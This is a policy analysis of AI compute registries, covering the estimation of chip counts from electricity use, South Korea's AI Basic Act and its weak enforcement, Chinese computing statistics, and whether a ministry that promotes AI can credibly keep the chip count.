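If it is full of AI chips, the number depends on their generation. MyBusinessFuture gives 10 to 12 kilowatts for a training server with eight chips, which is consistent with the figure of roughly 700 H100s per megawatt. A rack of 72 GB300s draws about 140 kilowatts, and cooling might add a tenth:

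72 chips ÷ 0.154 megawatts ≈ 470 chips per megawatt

The table uses 16-bit operations and assumes that chips run at 40 percent of their peak speed during training.

| What the 100 megawatts power | AI chips | Peak operations per second | Time to perform 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary servers | 0 | None on AI chips | – |
| 18 percent H100s, the rest ordinary servers | About 12,600 | 1.3 × 10^19 | 55 hours |
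| Only H100s | About 70,000 | 7 × 10^19 | 10 hours |
| Only GB300s | About 47,000 | 1.2 × 10^20 | 6 hours |

The GB300 site has a third fewer chips than the H100 site but about 1.7 times the computing capacity. Although both sites draw the same power, only the GB300 site would have had to report under the rule BIS proposed in 2024. An owner could also gain the extra capacity by replacing old chips with new ones, without drawing more power.

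A keeper could use the EU form to decide which sites to visit first, by dividing each site's installed power by the floor area of its computer rooms and starting with the densest. The average German site has about 1.1 kilowatts per square meter. A room of GB300 racks would have 14, even if each rack and its share of the aisles took up ten square meters. However, the consultants found implausible densities at about one site in nine, so some of those visits would be prompted by typing mistakes.

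Meter readings taken every few seconds would be more informative than yearly totals. During a large training run, thousands of chips can pause and restart together, so the site's power demand can jump by many megawatts. Demand is smoother at a site that uses finished models to answer customers' questions, but it is also smoother for most ordinary servers, so a smooth reading would not rule out AI chips.

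### What an energy agency could contribute

Electricity meters give a registry keeper evidence that does not come from the chip owner. A company that declares 20,000 H100s should need at most about 29 megawatts. If its meter showed a steady 60 megawatts, the unexplained 31 megawatts could power another 22,000 H100s, and the keeper would have specific grounds to ask for a warrant. Companies also apply for large grid connections years in advance, so the keeper would learn about a site before its chips arrived.

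The check is less useful for finding small losses. Forty missing H100s would reduce the reading by 57 kilowatts, well below the ordinary variation at a site that size. Chips in crates use no electricity, so an energy agency would have learned almost nothing about the sealed servers BIS found in Malaysia. Some AI sites also have their own gas turbines, and a keeper that read only the grid company's meter would miss that power. The EU rules sensibly require operators to measure every supply, including backup generators.

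Utility staff's access to data centres is of limited help, because they visit meters and substations but have no reason to open a customer's racks and no training to tell one chip from another. They could notice a new transformer or an undeclared hall, but the registry's keeper would still need its own inspectors to count serial numbers.

Not selling chips does not make energy agencies neutral. The EIA's parent department offers federal land for AI data centers, and BAFA's parent ministry wants more of them in Germany. The agencies do have a practical reason to want accurate figures, because a country that misjudges electricity demand may build power lines it does not need or run short of electricity. But the figures they need are in megawatts, and an error of 5,000 chips would rarely affect a decision about a power line.

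The keeper should therefore be a separate body with a legal right to the energy agency's data. The statute could require grid companies to report every data center connection above 300 kilowatts, and operators to report any power they generate themselves. The keeper would compare these figures with the owners' declarations each quarter. It should also be able to get meter readings directly from the grid companies, so that an energy ministry trying to attract a new data center could not withhold them.

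## Ministries in South Korea and China that promote AI and collect the records

South Korea's science ministry chooses which AI companies get chips, which an energy ministry does not usually do, even if it wants more data centers. Since January 2026, the science ministry has also enforced the country's AI law. In China, several of the bodies that plan or subsidize computing also count how much there is. Neither country has a full compute registry, but both show how a body that promotes AI uses information about it. The case for having one body promote AI and keep the records is also stronger than the nuclear cases suggest.

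### The Korean law

The Ministry of Science and ICT administers South Korea's AI Basic Act, which parliament passed in December 2024 and which took effect on January 22, 2026. The first article, as translated in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), combines protecting human rights and dignity with "strengthening national competitiveness". The table of contents from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) lists 17 articles on developing AI and its industry, including support for startups, exports and data centers, followed by ten on ethics and trust.

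The safety duties apply to AI systems whose training took at least 10^26 operations, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). In 2024, BIS proposed the same threshold for training reports. Asia Economy, a business newspaper, reports that the ministry drew on the thresholds in EU and Californian law and may adjust its own. A company with 10,000 H100s would need more than nine months to reach 10^26 operations. That is hundreds of times as many chips as Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored sites, yet the company could operate them without ever having to report to the ministry.

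When the act took effect, officials said that no model in service in South Korea or abroad met the criteria. Epoch AI had already estimated that xAI's Grok 4, an American model, took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train. Both statements may be true, because the ministry's draft rules combined the compute threshold with further tests of risk. But a ministry can more easily report that nobody qualifies when it applies criteria like these than when it counts chips.

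Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes September 2025 drafts under which a developer would send the ministry its safety results within three months of confirming that a system qualifies, then file every year after that. The developer would also report important changes within a month and serious incidents within seven days. The drafts offered several ways to measure training compute, including a theoretical estimate and hardware logs.

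These methods can give different answers. Suppose a company trains a model with 500 billion parameters (its internal numbers) on 30 trillion tokens (fragments of words). The usual estimate is six operations per parameter per token:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25

The model therefore falls just below the threshold. But if the logs record 20,000 H100s running for 150 days at 40 percent of their peak speed, the total is about 1.04 × 10^26, just above it. Failed runs might explain the difference, or the company might have picked the more convenient method. The ministry would need to know how many chips the company had, but the act does not require anyone to report that number.

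### Entry and fines

Article 40 lets the ministry demand data, inspect a company on site when it suspects a violation, and order the company to correct any violation it finds. Because the inspection power depends on suspicion, it would not cover a random count of chips. The act also exempts AI used solely for defense or national security, as National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University notes.

According to ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), the maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, half the price of one advanced chip. It applies to three violations: failing to tell users that they are dealing with certain kinds of AI, failing to appoint a Korean representative, and disobeying a corrective order. Failing to report is not one of them, so a developer that files nothing can wait for an order, comply with it and pay no fine. By contrast, an official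 who leaks a company's secrets can go to prison for three years.

Asia Economy's *'Investigation Authority to Minister of Science and ICT' Clause Processed* reports that the ministry added Article 40, the investigation power, on the day a parliamentary subcommittee approved the bill in November 2024. The ministry told lawmakers that it needed the power for cases such as deepfake crimes, and they passed it with little discussion. One parliamentary aide complained that a law meant to promote the industry now let the state investigate companies whenever it wanted.

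The ministry spent the next year limiting its new power. Asia Economy's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act* reports that in April 2025 the government said it might add exceptions. In October the minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told parliament that startups felt significant pressure from the prospect of investigations. Yoo (2025), in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*, reports that in December the ministry refused to suspend the duties but agreed to suspend fines.

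The resulting grace period lasts at least a year and covers investigations as well as fines. The International Trade Administration gives loss of life and human-rights violations as examples of exceptions, and Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* adds national damage. Forty missing chips would probably not fall under any of these exceptions.

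So far the ministry has mostly given advice, through a help desk that an industry association runs. The desk had received 461 online queries by late September 2026 (조, 2026, *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*). Of these, 212 were about transparency, including how to label AI-generated content, and 117 were about whether a system counted as "high-impact", a category for sensitive uses such as medicine and hiring. At most 132 were mainly about anything else, including the rules for the largest models.

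The ministry has delayed only the enforcement side of the act, while the promotional side has moved ahead. Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026) reports that public bodies must now consider AI products first. The ministry can fairly say that companies need time to learn new rules, and a year's grace is common for a new law.

### The argument over one ministry

Koreans have argued mostly about whether the act is too strict or too weak, and few have argued directly about who should hold the powers. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* (2025) reports that civic groups called the regulation "virtually non-existent" while industry warned that it would hurt competitiveness. Both complaints could be right, since a small company may spend heavily on paperwork that the ministry never reads.

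An interview in the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI Governance and Information Rights. (Part 1)* criticizes the science ministry for leading the drafting, leaving out civil society and building the law around support for industry. Yang Seung-yeop, writing for a Korean social policy institute, also finds that the act leans toward promoting AI. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* quotes ministry documents that say the grace period should have an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium".

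The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank that favors light regulation, by contrast wants the ministry to demand only documents strictly necessary to check compliance. It also rejects compute thresholds, because the amount of computing used in training is a poor guide to how a model will behave. That is a reasonable criticism of a safety rule, but it does not apply to a registry, which only has to record how much computing somebody has.

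The ministry and a presidential committee issued the government's AI action plan for 2026 to 2028, which aims to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. In 2025 the government set aside about 1.46 trillion won to buy some 13,000 advanced chips for Korean companies and researchers. The ministry would therefore have to register chips it had paid for.

It also runs a contest in which teams get state-funded chips to build national AI models. 박 (2026), in *[속보] 독파모 2차 평가, 업스테이지·SKT·LG AI연구원 통과*, reports that Upstage, SK Telecom and LG AI Research passed the second round in August. Motif Technologies failed, although its model had recently ranked first among the four on an outside index. Bae ran LG AI Research before he became minister. There is no sign that this affected the result, but an inspector who found chips missing there would have to report it to him.

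In 전자신문's *배경훈 부총리 “AI 속도조절 'No'…빠르고 더 안전하게 프론티어까지* (2026), Bae calls for pressing the accelerator boldly on research and industry while keeping brakes that work, and says South Korea is in no position to slow down. He may sincerely want both, but in the act's first year he has put off using most of the brakes.

### South Korea had already split nuclear power

South Korea no longer gives one ministry both roles for nuclear power. Until 2011, its science ministry funded nuclear research, regulated safety and was responsible for the country's nuclear material accounts. That arrangement had already failed once, in a way directly relevant to a compute registry.

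In 2000, scientists at South Korea's national laboratory, the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, used lasers to enrich about 0.2 grams of uranium, some of it to 77 percent, without declaring it to the IAEA. The science ministry oversaw the laboratory, and the technical center that handled the nuclear material accounts was attached to the laboratory. The government said it had not known about the experiments. It reported them in August 2004, after its new Additional Protocol obliged it to declare more of its nuclear research.

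The IAEA's director general called the failure to report a matter of serious concern, although the amounts were far too small for a bomb. South Korea moved the accounting center out of the laboratory that October and made it a separate institute in 2006. Japan's accounts had no such lapse despite the same conflict of interest, which in South Korea at least left the accountants too close to the people they were supposed to check.

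After the Fukushima accident, South Korea created the Nuclear Safety and Security Commission. It opened in October 2011 and took over safety, security and safeguards from the science ministry. In 2013 an incoming government planned to put it under a new science ministry, the forerunner of today's Ministry of Science and ICT. After objections, the government placed it under the prime minister instead, with a lower rank than before. The commission has nine members, four of whom parliament recommends.

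The commission could still miss problems after the separation. In February 2012 the Kori-1 reactor lost power for 12 minutes, and its managers hid this for a month. The commission had inspectors at the plant, but the news came out after a city councilor heard about it.

### Who counts computing in China

No single Chinese body keeps a compute registry. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology licenses commercial data centers and publishes national totals. The National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency, steers large data centers toward eight regional hubs. The National Data Administration, which opened under the commission in 2023, coordinates a scheme to connect the hubs into one computing network. All three are supposed to help computing grow.

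| Record | What the operator supplies | Status | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry ministry's telecom licenses | Company and type of service | In force | License holders |
| Energy reviews of new projects | Planned equipment and electricity use | In force | Some local approvals |
| China Computing Power Platform | Capacity and services on offer | Operating, with ten provinces connected by August 2025 | Totals and advertised services |
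| Monitoring of the national computing network | Capacity and use across the hubs | Partly a plan | Policy documents and totals |
| Internet regulator's filings for public chatbots | Details of the model and its safety | In force | Lists of approved models |

The energy reviews come closest to a compulsory record of sites. A new project generally needs one if it will use at least 5 million kilowatt-hours a year. That averages about 570 kilowatts, enough to power roughly 400 H100s, so the threshold is low enough to be useful. But the review takes place before construction, and an operator can later change the chips without using more power.

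The computing platforms mainly match buyers with idle machines. Reuters reported in July 2025 that many Chinese data centers were using only 20 to 30 percent of their capacity, and that the government wanted a national network to sell the rest. A 2025 industry ministry plan would give computing resources standard identifiers by 2026 and connect public computing nationwide by 2028. These identifiers describe computing that a customer can rent. No published national rule appears to require operators to list every AI chip by serial number, and a company that uses all its chips itself has little reason to offer any on a platform.

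China has no general AI law yet. One article of an amendment to its Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state both to building computing infrastructure and to strengthening the supervision of AI. In November 2026 the planning commission said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of AI systems, the news site ifeng reported. This was a statement of intent, and safety standards alone would not require anyone to declare chips.

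### Figures that outsiders struggle to use

Chinese official figures put the country's AI computing at 90 exaflops (an exaflop is 10^18 operations per second) at the end of 2024 and 788 exaflops in June 2025. Nobody installs that much hardware in six months. The earlier figure was probably for 32-bit numbers and the later one for 16-bit numbers, which AI chips process many times faster. At 16 bits the later figure equals:

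788 × 10^18 ÷ 10^15 = 788,000 H100s

The figure covers both Chinese and American chips, and many of the Chinese ones are slower, so the actual number of chips could be much higher. An outsider cannot calculate that number because the total is not broken down by chip type or site.

Planning documents are more specific but may overstate how many chips data centers will get. In July 2025 Bloomberg examined investment approvals and tenders for about three dozen data centers in China's western deserts and found plans for more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips. American officials told Bloomberg they believed there were about 25,000 such chips in all of China. Either the officials had missed most of the chips or the developers had promised local governments chips they could not get. Satellite photographs can confirm that a building exists, but not which explanation is right.

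Chinese policy also gives operators reasons to misreport their chips. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the government had told state-funded data centers to use only Chinese chips, and some provinces reportedly offered such sites cheaper electricity. An operator that declared smuggled Nvidia chips could lose its subsidy and would give American investigators evidence. The Chinese government might not want those chips recorded in its own database either.

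### The case for letting a promoter keep the registry

Companies are more willing to talk to a ministry that helps them. South Korea's help desk received its 461 queries in eight months, when companies had little immediate reason to fear a fine. In June 2026 OpenAI also signed a voluntary agreement with the country's AI Safety Institute, building on an earlier one with the science ministry (박, 2026, *오픈AI, 보안 이어 '안전' 韓과 협력 강화…AI안전연구소와 MOU*). A registry keeper could use such contacts to fix honest mistakes before they spread through the database.

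But a company that has sold chips illegally will not call the help desk, so the questions about how to fill in a form come from companies with nothing to hide. If the ministry hears about a problem early and advises the company on it, the ministry also has its own reason to keep the matter quiet. *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"* (심, 2026) reports that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has praised South Korea's emphasis on guidance as an example for other countries. A company may like this approach because it is sensible or because it is lenient, and we cannot tell which from its praise.

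Subsidies and permits give a ministry that promotes AI more leverage than most regulators have. For example, it could refuse to lend chips to anyone whose declaration was incomplete. South Korea budgeted about 112 million won for each state-funded chip, including the servers around it, so a company denied 1,000 chips would lose the use of hardware worth about 112 billion won. That is more than 3,700 times the maximum fine under the AI Basic Act.

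The ministry would have to be willing to disqualify a company. With only three left in its contest, removing one would cut the program by a third and embarrass the officials who chose it. Subsidies can also lead companies to report more than they have. In 2016 China's finance ministry found that a bus maker in Suzhou had used false production and sales records to claim about 260 million yuan for 1,131 electric vehicles. The company had even obtained registration papers for them.

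A better argument for letting a ministry that promotes AI keep the registry is its expertise. The Korean officials who judge national models and buy chips know what a training run needs, and a new agency would have to learn this or hire the same people. A law can make a ministry lend engineers to a separate keeper, but the ministry would choose which ones, and it would probably not send its best. Those engineers would also know that the ministry still decided their promotions.

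A new regulator may also be left short of money or staff, as India's nuclear board was. A finance ministry may see a small registry office as an easy saving. A registry inside a rich ministry could borrow staff and computers in a bad year, but the ministry could just as easily leave it short, as the American Atomic Energy Commission did with its safeguards work. That neglect would also be harder to see, because a division's budget, unlike a separate agency's, is often not published. A separate line in the state budget would largely solve this problem under either arrangement.

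### Two kinds of error

A ministry that promotes AI has reasons to tolerate errors in a compute registry. It may not check carefully for overcounting, because high capacity figures help it win funding and meet targets. It may also avoid looking for missing chips, because finding that chips are missing could harm the companies it promotes.

| Error | Who benefits | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips on order listed as installed | Ministry with a target, company seeking a subsidy | Open the listed racks |
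| Idle or broken chips counted at full speed | The same | Check power use and run a test |
| Sold chips still on the list | Seller, and the ministry that paid for them | Ask to see listed serial numbers |
| Smuggled or undeclared chips left out | Owner, and the ministry that supports it | Compare sales and power records, visit unlisted sites |

The errors can cancel out in the total. Suppose a province has 100,000 chips, but its register includes 8,000 that have not arrived and omits 8,000 smuggled chips. The total is correct, although 8 percent of the entries are false and 8 percent of the province's chips are missing.

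An inspector who picks 40 entries at random has about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one whose chip is missing. But even checking all 100,000 entries would not reveal the smuggled chips, because none of them is listed. If a ministry that promotes AI invites auditors to test only its entries, the audit may therefore miss the errors that matter most to a foreign government. Auditors also need the power to look for unlisted chips using other records, such as electricity meter readings and customs data.

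### Would another government believe the count?

An ally that wants to plan data centers with South Korea could probably accept the science ministry's figures. A rival that had agreed to limit its own computing would want stronger evidence, because every government under such an agreement would gain from undercounting. A ministry that had spent years building up the industry would also want to undercount to protect that industry.

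Earlier boasts would then be of some use. If China had published a total equal to 788,000 H100s and later declared 500,000 under a treaty, it would have to explain the difference. It could plausibly say that its provinces had exaggerated. In 2017 the governor of Liaoning province admitted that local governments there had padded their fiscal figures for years. But other countries could at least ask about a total published when China had an incentive to overstate its compute.

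China's response to inflated provincial statistics also partly supports moving the compute count away from ministries that promote AI. Provinces used to calculate their own economic output, and their leaders' careers depended partly on the result. Starting with the 2019 figures, the National Bureau of Statistics has directed the calculation. This should reduce exaggeration that gives one province an advantage over another, but not exaggeration that the central government wants.

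An outside audit can expose pressure to change official figures, but it may do so late. In September 2023, South Korea's Board of Audit and Inspection said that the previous president's office and the land ministry had pressed the state body that tracks apartment prices to change its figures at least 94 times between 2017 and 2021. Former officials denied wrongdoing and called the audit political. The auditors announced their findings after a change of government and two years after the last alleged incident, by which time smugglers could have moved a warehouse of chips many times.

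A separate unit inside the ministry could work faster if the law gave its head a fixed term, control over its staff and the right to publish without the minister's approval. It would also need sales records directly from chip makers, and auditors who could look for undeclared sites. This might well be enough for domestic planning, and a country that needs a registry quickly could start with such a unit. The minister would still decide which companies got subsidies, so the unit should send its findings to parliament and the minister at the same time.

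A treaty partner would have no reason to trust protections that the other government could repeal. Foreign inspectors made Japan's nuclear accounts believable while a promotional ministry was still responsible for them, and the laboratory's experiments in South Korea came to light only through a new international declaration. A promotional ministry could also keep the compute registry under an AI treaty, but other countries should then insist on choosing which racks to inspect, seeing the sales records and visiting undeclared sites. If the ministry refused, they would have to treat its count as unverified and rely on their own intelligence.
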